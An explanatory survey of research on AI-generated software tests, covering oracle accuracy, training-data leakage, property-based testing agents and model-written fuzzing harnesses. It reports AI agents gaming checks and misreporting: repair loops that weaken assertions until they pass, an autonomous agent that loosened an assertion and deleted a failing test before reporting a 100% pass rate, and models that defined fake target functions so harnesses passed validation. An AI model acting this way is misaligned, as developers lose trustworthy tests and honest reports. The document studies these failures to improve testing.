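A test can miss a fault because it never tries the input that exposes it, or because it tries the input and accepts the wrong answer. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore measured two things. A test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program and the correct one return different outputs for the test's input, whatever the assertion contains. It *detects* the fault if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. With the faulty `bump_version`, the possibilities look like this:

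| Assertion | Triggers the fault? | Detects the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| `bump_version("1.2.2") == "1.2.3"` | No, both programs return "1.2.3" | No |
| `bump_version("1.2.9") == "1.3.0"` | Yes | No, it passes on the faulty program |
| `bump_version("1.2.9") == "1.3"` | Yes | No, it fails on both programs |
| `bump_version("1.2.9") == "1.2.10"` | Yes | Yes |

Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest rates of triggering the faulty behaviour. Models that saw the faulty code often triggered it at higher rates, but then wrote the wrong expected value.

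Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the difference in detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions alone and 7,789 with chain-of-verification, but the smaller set detected more faults. GPT-5-mini did best with its smallest set, which it also wrote from the descriptions alone. Average line coverage was above 90% in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and condition. In the same-conversation condition it ranged from 95% to 99%, about the same as for tests from the descriptions alone. The assertions are therefore the most likely cause, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't directly measure how many were correct.

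Models from two years earlier had more trouble choosing inputs. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) attributed about 75% of the defects that the models' valid tests missed to the lack of a specific input needed to trigger the defect. Better inputs would have helped those tests, but they would not help a test that already calls `bump_version("1.2.9")` and accepts "1.3.0".

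### What correct code adds

Including correct code in the prompt can help a model write tests that catch more bugs, but incorrect code makes the tests less accurate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, five different prompts for the same tasks. About 72% of the tests were correct when the prompt contained only a description, 73.9% when it also contained correct code, and 47.1% when it also contained incorrect code. Tests written with correct code caught 47% of a set of known bugs, compared with about 41% for tests written from the description alone.

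A tester usually doesn't know whether the code the model is reading is correct, since finding that out is the purpose of the test. Huang and colleagues advise testers to give the model only the description when they aren't sure the code is correct. Their check on real projects is consistent with this advice, as tests written from correct code caught 13.5% of bugs and tests written from incorrect code caught 7.1%. But this comparison covers only 41 tasks. For most of the nearly one thousand real tasks they tried, the models wrote no correct tests.

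In the same study, incorrect code from elsewhere lowered test accuracy by 17.1 points on average, while a model's own incorrect code lowered it by 8.5. This is the opposite of what would be expected if models were worst at noticing their own mistakes. But in the July 2026 experiment, faulty code that appeared in the conversation as the model's own answer still lowered fault detection by 8 to 18 points.

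### Assertions the model may have seen before

Many published scores for model-written assertions come from old public benchmarks. Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their fixes and tests, has been public since 2014, so most models' training data probably includes it. A model that has seen the developers' test for a bug can reproduce its assertion from memory. The assertion looks like a correct inference about what the program should do, but the same model might do much worse on code it has never seen. This *leakage* inflates scores for working out the correct result, because the remembered assertion comes from someone who already knew it.

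Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues avoided the problem in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* (2025) by using only tests that developers had added after 1 September 2024, the latest training cutoff among their models. They collected 13,866 assertions from 135 Java projects, removed each one from its test, and asked ten open models of different sizes to write the missing line. The prompt contained the earlier lines of the test and the code of the methods it called.

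About 29% of the best model's answers contained the developer's assertion or formed part of it, compared with about 3% for the smallest models. Comparing text undercounts correct answers, since two assertions can mean the same thing in different words. Extra source code from the surrounding classes barely helped.

The researchers also measured mutation scores, which look much better. Tests with model-written assertions detected 43% of mutants on average, compared with 45% for the developers' assertions and 19% for the same tests with none. But these figures come from one model and four projects. The model wrote 79 assertions, of which 32 didn't compile and 8 failed. The researchers checked the 8 by hand and found them all wrong. The 43% is based only on the other 39, which all agreed with the existing program. One project also raised the average considerably. The model's assertions scored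 79% there, compared with 61% for the developers', but they scored lower than the developers' on the other three projects.

The cutoff removes leaked tests, but the models may still have seen older versions of the code that the tests call. Molinelli and colleagues also didn't run their models on older tests for comparison, so their study can't show how large the inflation is. Leakage is also a concern in newer work on Defects4J. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) had models write assertions from business requirements, without any code, and found that the assertions agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. Testers would want this result, but the bugs had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

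### How repair changes the expected value

In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), about half of the model-written tests failed, and the main reason was probably a wrong expected result. Discarding them would waste half of the output, so many tools try to repair failing tests. When an assertion fails, most of these tools assume, as CoverUp does, that the program is right and the test is wrong.

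Some tools apply the assumption automatically. MuTAP, from *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (2023), runs the program on the test's input and replaces an expected value that doesn't match with the program's output. *YATE* (2025) describes a tool that does the same for plain strings and numbers, and asks a model to handle the complicated cases. MockMill, the tool in *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026), sends the error to a model and by default treats the failure as a fault in the test, although users can inspect failing tests. Any of these procedures would probably change the one useful assertion for the faulty `bump_version` from "1.2.10" to "1.3.0".

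A model that does the repair has another way out, which is to write an assertion that demands less. Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, give an example from ChatAssert, a tool that returns each error to the model and asks for a fix. The test adds a connection to a pool and should check that the pool now holds one connection under its key. The model used the wrong key, and its assertion went through three versions:

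```java
assertEquals(1, cm.count("default"));
assertTrue(cm.count("default") > 0);
assertNotNull(cm);
```

The last version passes, but it checks only that the pool exists. The right correction was to change the key.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on 500 tests from 38 Java projects, each with one assertion missing. With GPT-5-mini, a single answer without repair passed 61% of the time, and ChatAssert passed 73% of the time. They also compared the strength of the assertions on 183 tests that every method had passed, using a score in which 100% roughly means detecting as many mutants as the developers' own assertion. The single answers scored 91.7% and ChatAssert's scored 86.3%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the scores were 92.8% and 87.5%. An assertion that is always true scored about 40%, because some mutants crash the test before it reaches the assertion.

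ChatAssert does more than repair, so the loop may not account for the whole drop. But the assertions that passed only in later rounds tended to be weaker than the earlier ones, which is consistent with repair weakening them. Repair still had a net benefit across all the tests with usable mutants, where ChatAssert scored 61.6% and the single answers 54.6%, because more of ChatAssert's tests passed. Li and colleagues got better results without a repair loop, by letting the model look up values in a debugger before it wrote the assertion. Their tool, DCAware, passed 88% of the time and scored 92.8% on the shared tests. Like the others, it treats the current program as correct, so its assertions, though strong, record present behaviour and can't reveal existing faults.

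Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, describes a system of agents that repaired its own tests of a company's web application without supervision. In one test, it changed `expect(value).toBe(5)` to `expect(value).toBeTruthy()`, which any number except zero satisfies. In another group of tests, it deleted a case that kept failing and then reported a 100% pass rate. Lee studied 300 reports from a single system and does not estimate how common such incidents are. He recommends that a person approve any change to an assertion and any removal of a test.

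Data on merged code is more reassuring. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese and Salzano, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests (proposed code changes) that 391 Java projects had accepted. Those with signs of a coding agent's involvement added tests more often than the others, but modified and deleted them less often, with 23% to 49% lower odds of deletion. If agents routinely weakened existing tests to get their changes through, one would expect more modifications and deletions. However, developers had accepted these changes, often presumably after review, and a count of modified tests doesn't show whether an assertion became stricter or looser. It also misses assertions that an agent weakened before anyone else saw them.

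### When current behaviour is the right answer

An expected result copied from the program is useful if the program is already right. *Regression testing* is meant to catch later changes that alter behaviour people rely on, so the tester needs a record of present behaviour. EvoSuite has generated tests this way for years. Huang and colleagues conclude that model-written tests suit mature code and are more likely to "bake in" errors on new code.

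*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that models with relevant project code in the prompt wrote regression tests that caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. This shows that generated tests can guard against a bug's return where existing tests would not. The human tests were general-purpose, however, so the comparison doesn't show that a model beats a developer who is writing a test for a known bug.

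Much code has no usable description, and a model that writes tests from a description alone can't use the program to correct its mistakes. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Meets Verification* that only 35% to 51% of the tests a Gemma model wrote for BigCodeBench problems were valid, so their tool checks tests for agreement across several samples. A team that has a model write tests without the code therefore gets more independent tests but has to sort out more wrong ones.

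A poor description may still be a better basis for writing tests than faulty code. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated their July 2026 experiment on MBPP with weakened task descriptions. One version left information out, another used vague wording, and the third altered the sentence structure and formatting. Tests written from these descriptions alone still detected more faults than tests written from the description and the code together, by 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points respectively. For some models, the weakened descriptions led to more detected faults than the originals, though not consistently. MBPP dates from 2021, so a model may have recognised some tasks from its training and filled in the missing details from memory. It could not do this with a vague requirement for a company's internal software.

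An accurate description can also leave the exact result open. Liang and colleagues give the example of a requirement to sort a list of people by age, which doesn't settle the order of two people who are both 40. A test that expects one exact output will fail a correct program that puts them in the other order. The requirement supports checking only that the ages never decrease and that nobody is missing from the list.

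## Does it help to have the model state a general rule?

The two checks on a list sorted by age are general rules that hold for any list, so a tester can apply them without knowing the right output for a particular one. A model that states such a rule can still get it wrong, but it doesn't have to supply an expected value for each input, and a conventional program can search for inputs that break the rule.

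### One rule and many inputs

Suppose a project stores version numbers in a database as single integers. One function packs the three parts together and another unpacks them:

```python
def encode(version):
    major, minor, patch = version
    return major * 10000 + minor * 100 + patch

def decode(number):
    return number // 10000, number // 100 % 100, number % 100
```

Version 1.2.9 becomes 10209. Whatever format the project had chosen, decoding an encoded version should give the original back. Testers call this a *round-trip* rule. Here it is as a *property-based test*, written for Hypothesis, a widely used Python framework:

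```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

part = st.integers(min_value=0)

@given(st.tuples(part, part, part))
def test_round_trip(version):
    assert decode(encode(version)) == version
```

The last line is the rule. The lines above it define a *generator*, which describes the inputs to try: any three whole numbers from zero up. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default and runs the test on each. If the test fails on (4, 7, 2318), Hypothesis *shrinks* that input by looking for simpler ones that still fail. It would probably end at (0, 0, 100), which encodes to 100 and decodes to (0, 1, 0). Anyone can rerun that counterexample without a model.

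Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form. For a program `f`, a rule `P` and a condition `pre` that marks valid inputs, the test approximates this statement by sampling:

```
for every input x:  if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))
```

A pass means only that the rule held for the inputs tried. A failure on an invalid input, or on a rule the program isn't required to follow, is usually a false alarm. If the project guarantees that no part of a version exceeds 99, then a failure on (0, 0, 100) is a false alarm and the generator needs an upper limit.

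A rule also checks less than an exact expected answer does. If `encode` and `decode` both swap the minor and patch numbers, the round-trip test still passes, much like the array test in TinyMonOS. A sorting function that drops elements still satisfies the rule that its output is in order, so the test needs a second rule to catch the bug.

Round trips are only one kind of rule. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a *metamorphic relation* as a necessary relation between the results of several runs. For example, the sine of π − x must equal the sine of x, and a tester can check this without knowing either value in advance. Other rules compare a program with a second implementation or check one output against a documented condition.

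### An agent that looks for rules

Developers have been slow to adopt property-based testing, largely because good rules are hard to find. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave that job to a coding agent. Their tool is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for working in a terminal, and it sets out six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a file, a module or a function.
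2. Read its code and documentation, and the code that calls it.
3. Propose rules that this material supports.
4. Write them as Hypothesis tests.
5. Run the tests and judge each failure. After a false alarm, return to step 4 and revise the test. After a pass, check that the test is meaningful.
6. Write a bug report with the failing input, a short script that reproduces the failure and, where possible, a patch.

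The prompt forbids rules that the model merely believes to be true. It also tells the agent to prefer a generator that misses some valid inputs over one that produces invalid ones. Step 5 matters even when a test passes. In one run, the agent noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors. It removed the wrapper, and the test then failed, exposing a bug.

One of the bugs was in `slice_dictionary`, a function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service that should split a dictionary into chunks. The agent proposed a round-trip rule that joining the chunks must restore the dictionary. Hypothesis found that splitting `{'0': 0, '00': 0}` into chunks of one returned the first entry twice and lost the other. The maintainers merged a patch.

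Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages. It wrote 984 bug reports, which cost $5,474 in model fees, or $5.56 each. To estimate how many were valid, they had Opus 4.1 score every report and drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two authors judged each of the 50 and found 28 (56%) valid, and 16 (32%) both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers.

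The share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower, because the sample left out the fifth that the model rated worst. The judgements were also difficult. Before the two reviewers discussed their disagreements, their kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. With only 50 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid reports runs from 42% to 70%.

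The paper's estimate of $9.93 per valid bug assumes that 56% of all the reports are valid. If the lowest-rated fifth contained no valid bugs, the figure would be about $12.40. Neither amount includes people's time, which may well cost more. In a later phase, three experts reviewed each high-priority candidate, and review took an average of one hour per bug.

A model's score did help decide which reports to read first. After the initial review, Maaz and colleagues wrote a new scoring guide, had Opus 4.1 apply it to every report, and read all 21 that received full marks. Eighteen were valid, and 17 of those were worth reporting.

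Naziri and colleagues tested the same method a year later with Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included PostgreSQL, OpenSSH and the compilers GCC and Clang. They ran the finished tests for a long time and sampled 30 of the distinct failures, of which 9 were real bugs. This 30% isn't comparable with the earlier 56%, because it comes from failures that nobody had yet triaged. In a separate bug hunt, a model filtered the failures, and the researchers read and reproduced each candidate before reporting it. They filed 180 reports, of which maintainers have confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs.

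Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes, uncaught errors or hangs, so a tool that looks only for crashes would have missed them. One test concerned cronie, which runs scheduled jobs on Unix systems. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day from Sunday, which excludes Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line program that followed the manual and compared the program's schedule with cronie's, which included midnight on a Monday. The expected schedule still relied on a model's reading of the manual, but a maintainer can check that reading against the manual.

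### Plausible rules that nobody intended

The agent tested `easter`, a function in the Python date library dateutil, against the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, one calculation method returned 19 April, which is a Friday in Python's calendar, and another returned Sunday 5 May. The agent reported both dates as errors.

The two dates are the same day in different calendars. According to dateutil's *easter* documentation, method 1 works in the Julian calendar, and method 2 converts the result to the Gregorian calendar, the one in everyday use. The two calendars will be 16 days apart in 2480. Python's date type assumes the Gregorian calendar, so it gives a Julian date the wrong weekday. Orthodox Easter can also fall in May, as it did in 2024. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but agreed it was confusing. The agent's suggested patch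 would have made the function raise an error for both correct answers.

The property-based test in that report is also flawed. It wraps its assertions in code that ignores every exception, including the one Python raises when an assertion fails, so the test as printed can never fail. The report's separate script does reproduce the dates.

The other mistake involved requests, a popular library for fetching web pages. It keeps the names of web status codes in an object called `codes`, so that `codes["not_found"]` gives 404. The object's class is named `LookupDict` and inherits from `dict`, Python's dictionary type, so the agent inferred that it should behave like a dictionary, but it doesn't. Maaz and colleagues report that someone made the same complaint in 2022, and a maintainer replied that the class was not meant to work like a dictionary. Even people who know the code can disagree about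 this. In a GitHub discussion, one participant insisted that the class has all the dictionary methods and changes only how a lookup works, and another replied by showing that `codes.keys()` comes back empty.

Maaz and colleagues call this problem *intent ambiguity*, meaning that the agent can't tell a deliberate design from a bug. Both rules had some support in the code, as the prompt required, and both counterexamples were repeatable. Rerunning `easter(2480, method=1)` gives a Friday every time, but that doesn't show whether it should be a Sunday. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only the maintainers can decide which rule is correct.

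### Inputs the generator never tries

A test based on a correct rule finds a bug only if the generator produces an input for which the code breaks the rule. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models miss bugs, using 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and divided into 100 problems. The agent receives the faulty library and its documentation. A bug counts as found only if one of the agent's tests fails on the faulty library and passes after the researchers remove that one bug. No model or person has to judge the result, but the method requires a known bug and its fix.

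When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%, compared with 39% with an open-ended prompt that only asked for a failing test. Most of this gain came from testing more thoroughly, because Opus 4.8 usually stopped after exposing one bug when given the open-ended prompt. A shorter prompt that told it to use Hypothesis and cover all the documented behaviour worked as well as the full one, which also listed kinds of rule to look for. Grok 4.1 Fast did 8 points worse with the property-based prompt than with the open-ended one.

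The reasons for missing bugs also changed. In a sample of failures examined by Jing and colleagues, 59% of those from the open-ended prompt came from a wrong expected value, and another 32% came from tests that tried only a few hand-picked inputs. With the property-based prompt, the most common causes were generators written to discard the inputs that would have revealed the bug (31%) and generators whose range was too narrow (31%). Stating a rule therefore seems to reduce wrong expected values, but it makes the choice of generator more important.

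An agent can make a generator too narrow while triaging a failure. Suppose a model sees the counterexample (0, 0, 100) and decides that no project has a hundred patch releases. It limits each part of the version number to 99, and the round-trip test then passes. This is correct if the project guarantees that limit, but otherwise it hides a bug. Naziri and colleagues found a similar case in a function from PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. The agent reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the calls that caused it. They recommend that such tools record which inputs they exclude.

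Software can check some properties of a generator. In the framework presented in *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026), coding agents write the generators and the user supplies a function that recognises valid inputs. For database files, this function can be SQLite's built-in check. The framework draws 10,000 inputs and verifies that each is valid. Keles reports 349 bugs in 14 systems. The tests found some of them by comparing a program with an established one, such as a rewrite of git with git itself. Variety is harder to check than validity. The agents try to raise measurements such as input length and code coverage, but Keles found that an agent can do so without making the tests better at finding bugs.

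### Writing the rules before reading the code

Agentic PBT takes its rules from the code and the surrounding documentation. This suits a mature library, whose documentation records its developers' decisions. An application that a coding agent has just written has no such record, and its comments may repeat the code's mistakes. In *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the agent therefore first reads only the product requirements and lists rules in plain language. It then reads the code to look for inputs that might break them. It may add and refine rules at that stage, but it must not treat the code as the authority on what is correct.

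They tested the method on 25 web applications, each built by a coding agent from a requirements document. For comparison, they ran a version of Agentic PBT that was given only the code. Both methods used Claude Opus 5 and cost about $8 per application.

| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |

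The two methods found 169 distinct candidate bugs between them, but only 70 in common. The difference between their totals, 126 and 113, is not statistically significant. When Shukla and colleagues ran each method twice more, the code-only version found more candidates both times. But the methods consistently differed in the kinds of candidates they found. Failures to handle malformed input made up 42% to 48% of the code-only version's candidates in each run, compared with 26% or 27% for the other method.

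Rules from the requirements tended to expose broken workflows. The requirements for a photo-sharing application state that following a public account takes effect immediately. The agent tested this rule for pairs of users with six different histories. The rule failed for users who had asked to follow the account while it was private and tried again after it became public. Their requests stayed pending and the account's posts never reached their feeds, even though each step of the code looked reasonable on its own.

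Rules from the code tended to expose careless handling of odd values. In a shop application, some routes rejected a malformed number with a proper message, and the agent tested whether all of them did. Several crashed instead. In an events application, it tested whether the system stored the same username that the registration form accepted. The form checked the name as typed, but the system converted some Unicode characters before saving it, so a few users could register and then not log in. The requirements didn't mention Unicode conversion, so this rule couldn't be taken directly from them.

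Shukla and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of where the rules came from. One agent froze its rules after reading the requirements and another after reading the code. The requirements-based rules led to 78 candidate bugs and the code-based rules to 117, with 37 in common. Reading the requirements seems to turn up bugs that reading the code doesn't, but it is a poor replacement for reading the code.

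### How the researchers counted the bugs

The number of bugs in those 25 applications is unknown, so Shukla and colleagues had another instance of Claude Opus 5 review the failing tests. Given the code, the requirements and both methods' tests without labels, it decided which failures came from real bugs and grouped the tests that had found the same bug. The same model had written the tests, so the reviewer may make the same mistakes.

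Two authors checked 25 of the 169 candidates by hand. They judged all 25 genuine defects, though they were unsure whether four of them mattered in practice. If the 25 were a random sample, a reviewer that was wrong about 11% of the candidates would still pass this check about one time in 20, so as many as 19 of the 169 may not be bugs. Removing them wouldn't change the overall result much.

The authors checked whether each candidate was valid and what kind of fault it was, but not whether the model reviewer had grouped the tests correctly, so their check gives less support to the figure of 70 shared bugs. If the model counted one bug as two, the methods would appear to overlap less than they do. The grouping does vary somewhat. When the model reviewed the same tests again as part of a larger pool, the totals rose from 126 to 131 and from 113 to 118.

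PBT-Bench avoids the problem because its bugs are planted and a fail-then-pass check replaces the reviewer. The requirements-first method found 321 of the 365 bugs (88%) and Agentic PBT found 309 (85%), with 288 in common. Both agents received the documentation this time, and it describes individual functions rather than what users want to do, which may be why the methods overlapped so much more. Shukla and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original documentation for their experiment because it sometimes stated the rule, or even the bug, outright. The scores that Jing and colleagues reported may therefore be somewhat too high.

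### What a broken rule leaves open

A general rule makes part of the oracle problem checkable by machine. Anyone with the rule and a counterexample can confirm that the program breaks the rule on that input. Someone still has to decide whether the input is legitimate, whether the developers wanted the rule, and how to repair the program.

In Maaz and colleagues' experiment, the agent stated a correct rule for a NumPy function but suggested a wrong repair. The function, `numpy.random.wald`, draws random numbers from a distribution that contains only positive values, and the agent found that it sometimes returned negative ones. The agent suggested replacing any negative number with zero. That would have passed its test, which required only that no value be below zero, but the numbers would still have been inaccurate. The researchers traced the error to a loss of precision in the formula and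 rewrote the calculation, and NumPy's maintainers merged their version.

In one of Shukla and colleagues' applications, a chat program, the correct repair depended on the requirements. A member with the right permission may remove anyone who doesn't outrank them, including members of equal rank. The code implemented this rule twice, once to decide whether to show the "remove" button and once to carry out the removal. For two members of equal rank, the button was hidden but the removal worked. Both methods found the contradiction. The code-only agent, which had tested only whether the two implementations agreed, proposed changing the removal to match the button, which would have broken the requirement. The agent that had read the requirements first correctly identified the button as the fault.

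## When a model sets up fuzzing, how many of the crashes are real bugs?

A fuzzer uses crashes as its oracle, and anyone with the saved input can usually reproduce a crash without a model. But a crash shows only that something in the running process went wrong. When testers fuzz a library, that process includes a *harness*, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library's functions. A faulty harness can crash a correct library, and models now write many harnesses. In published experiments, from about 14% to over 99% of the crashes that a tool presented as bugs were false alarms, depending on the experiment.

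### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs and repeats a short cycle, which Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, describe as follows:

1. It picks an input from the collection, favouring inputs whose variants have reached new code before.
2. It changes the input at random, for example by flipping bits or by inserting or deleting blocks of bytes.
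3. It runs the program on the result and records which branches run.
4. It keeps the new input if it reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, and otherwise discards it.

The starting inputs are called *seeds*. Developers usually compile the program with a *sanitizer*, extra code that stops the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

Suppose a C library has a function `parse_version` that reads a version string. A harness for it could look like this:

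```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char *text = malloc(size + 1);
    memcpy(text, data, size);
    text[size] = '\0';
    parse_version(text);
    free(text);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with new bytes each time. Strings in C end with a zero byte, which the fuzzer's data usually lacks, so the harness adds one. Without that line, `parse_version` would read past the end of the text, and the sanitizer would report a memory error inside `parse_version`, although that function is correct.

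Experienced people rarely leave such mistakes in place for long. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source software, has traditionally used harnesses that people wrote. Kilian and Ingram (2026), who work on software security at Google, write in *From Finding to Fixing* that the service delivers bugs with "a near-zero false positive rate". But harnesses take expertise to write, and many functions in the service's projects don't have one.

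### Where a model can take part

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, divide fuzzing into preparing the program, managing seeds, choosing which seed to use next, making new inputs, and running them. Researchers have tried models in most of these phases. The consequences of a mistake depend on the job:

| The model's job | What it produces | What a mistake causes |
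|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Starting inputs, or scripts that build them | Wasted fuzzing time |
| Input generator | A program that produces random, well-formed inputs | Wasted time and missed code |
| Harness | The code between the fuzzer and the library | False crashes, or a target that the fuzzer never reaches |
| Help at a coverage plateau | A new seed or harness aimed at code not yet reached | The same as for any other seed or harness |
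| Crash analysis | A verdict on whether a crash is a bug | A false report or a lost bug |

A bad seed rarely causes a false alarm, because the program reads it as it would any user's file. If the harness is sound and the program crashes on the seed, the program has mishandled an input. A bad harness can cause false alarms by calling the library in a way that no correct program would.

A model is too slow to write every input. CodaMosa, which queried a model when its search for unit tests stalled, waited about seven seconds per answer, or fewer than 1,600 answers in three hours. In Vikram and Padhye's experiments on Bouncy Castle, a Java cryptography library, the fuzzer ran almost 600 inputs per second, or about 6.4 million in three hours. Most tools therefore call a model a limited number of times to write a script, a generator or a harness. The fuzzer then uses that code millions of times,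 repeating any mistake in it.

TitanFuzz, an influential early system from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (2022), relied on models more heavily. It had them write and vary whole programs that call the deep-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Changing random bytes in such a program almost always breaks it. TitanFuzz also compared runs that should agree, so that it could recognise wrong results as well as crashes. It detected 65 bugs, of which 41 had been confirmed as previously unknown.

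### Seeds and generators

*Directed fuzzing* aims at one chosen function, such as one that a recent patch changed. *SEEDSMITH* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses models only before such a run begins. One agent starts from the chosen function, searches the code for a route to it, and reports what an input must contain to cause a crash there. A cheaper model turns the report into Python scripts that build test files, because models can't reliably write the raw bytes of an image or an archive. SeedSmith runs the program on these files and sends the results back to the model, for up to ten rounds, before the fuzzer starts.

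One of the paper's examples is a version of the web server nginx with a planted bug. The memory error occurs only if a request's `Range` header contains the flag `-r`. The program reaches the faulty function through function pointers, which the directed fuzzer's code analysis couldn't follow, and the fuzzer failed to reach the function in 24 hours. SeedSmith's agent worked out the route and the flag by reading the code.

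On 23 bugs from the Magma benchmark, SeedSmith's seeds made the fuzzer AFL++ trigger crashes 11.5 times faster and the directed fuzzer AFLGo 14.7 times faster, both as geometric means. Almost all of the gain for AFL++ came from five bugs where the model's own file crashed the program before the fuzzer had changed it. Zhu and colleagues counted each of those crashes as taking one second. On the remaining bugs, the average speedup calculated from their published times is less than 1.2. Some crashes took longer with SeedSmith's seeds. For example, a third fuzzer, AFLRun, took 22.5 hours instead of 17.3 to trigger a bug in the database SQLite. Magma's bugs are also public, so the model may have known some of them.

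SeedSmith did help on a second benchmark, ARVO, which collects real bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. Fuzzers using SeedSmith's seeds triggered 16 of 115 bugs that the fuzzers AFL++ and AFLRun never triggered with the default seeds.

A model can also write an input generator, like the Hypothesis generator for version numbers. Vikram and Padhye built Gentoo, in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 reads the program under test, writes a generator, tries it in two-minute fuzzing sessions and revises it for up to an hour. Each generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, depending on the version of Gentoo. On four of seven Java programs, at least one version of Gentoo achieved significantly higher branch coverage than human-written generators in three-hour fuzzing runs.

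Coverage guidance hardly helped the agent's generators. Vikram and Padhye ran each generator twice, once with a coverage-guided fuzzer and once with purely random choices. Guidance raised the coverage of human-written generators by 40% on average, but it changed the coverage of the agent's generators by only −0.1% to 2.0%, and never significantly. This is probably because the agent had already built the format's rules into its generators. For a program that unpacks BZip2 files, the human-written generator produced random bytes, so the fuzzer had to find the file header by trial and error, while the agent's generator wrote valid headers and compression tables from the start. Part of the agent's advantage therefore comes from being compared with weak human-written generators.

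The agent sometimes did much worse than a good human-written generator. On BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java code, its generators reached 54% less coverage than the human-written one, which built its test files with BCEL's own functions. The agent had BCEL's source code but assembled the files byte by byte instead of using those functions, and BCEL often rejected the files early. The whole comparison measures coverage, so it doesn't show which generators find more bugs.

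### The harness loop and its three checks

Systems that write harnesses with a model mostly follow the same loop. The model *generates* a harness from the target function's definition and other project code, the system *compiles* it, the model *repairs* it using the compiler's error messages, and the system *validates* it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, a different team from the one behind TELPA, list three common checks:

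- The harness calls the target function.
- A short run, typically of 30 to 60 seconds, doesn't crash. The system assumes that such an early crash comes from the harness.
- Coverage rises during the run.

A harness that fails a check goes back to the model for repair. The checks are automatic, and a useless harness can pass all three.

A harness can pass without testing the real code, most simply when the model writes its own version of the target. If the model can't work out how to call the real `parse_version`, it can define a function of that name inside the harness. The harness then compiles, calls the fake function and doesn't crash. Yang and colleagues ran the loop on 85 C functions with little project code in the prompt. Of the harnesses that passed, 24 of 61 from DeepSeek V3.2 contained a fake definition, as did 6 of 56 from Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding examples of how the project uses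 the function eliminated the fakes for Claude Haiku 4.5, but DeepSeek V3.2 still produced 23 in 70.

Yang and colleagues then built HarnessAgent, which rejects any harness that defines a function with the target's name and lets the model search the project's code for definitions and usage. With up to three attempts per function, HarnessAgent produced a working harness for 88% of 65 C functions and 81% of 178 C++ functions. The name check would not catch other invented functions, such as `create_buffer_mock`, a helper the model made up in one harness for the DNS server Bind9 instead of using the library's own set-up function. The compiler rejected that harness.

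A harness can also contain a call to the target function that never runs. When Yang and colleagues ran HarnessAgent's harnesses for an hour, 12.5% never reached the target, and 75% increased its coverage.

Other harnesses reach the target but test little of it. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the compression library zlib. A harness calls `deflate`, the function that compresses data, and passes every check. But it never sets the optional file header, so the code that writes the header can't run, whatever bytes the fuzzer supplies. When coverage stalls this way, the harness has to change. Their system, also called FuzzAgent, finds the largest block of unexecuted branches, traces back to the condition that keeps it from running, and asks a model which library calls would change that condition. In the zlib example, the answer is to call `deflateInit2`, then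 `deflateSetHeader`, then `deflate`. Without this coverage analysis, FuzzAgent reached 18.5% fewer branches across 20 libraries.

### A false crash deep inside a video encoder

A harness can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Lyu and colleagues give an example from libaom, a library that encodes video in the AV1 format. Simplified, the harness does this:

```c
format = provider.ConsumeBool() ? I420 : I444;

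planes[0] = malloc(width * height);
planes[1] = malloc(width * height / 4);
planes[2] = malloc(width * height / 4);

aom_codec_encode(...);
```

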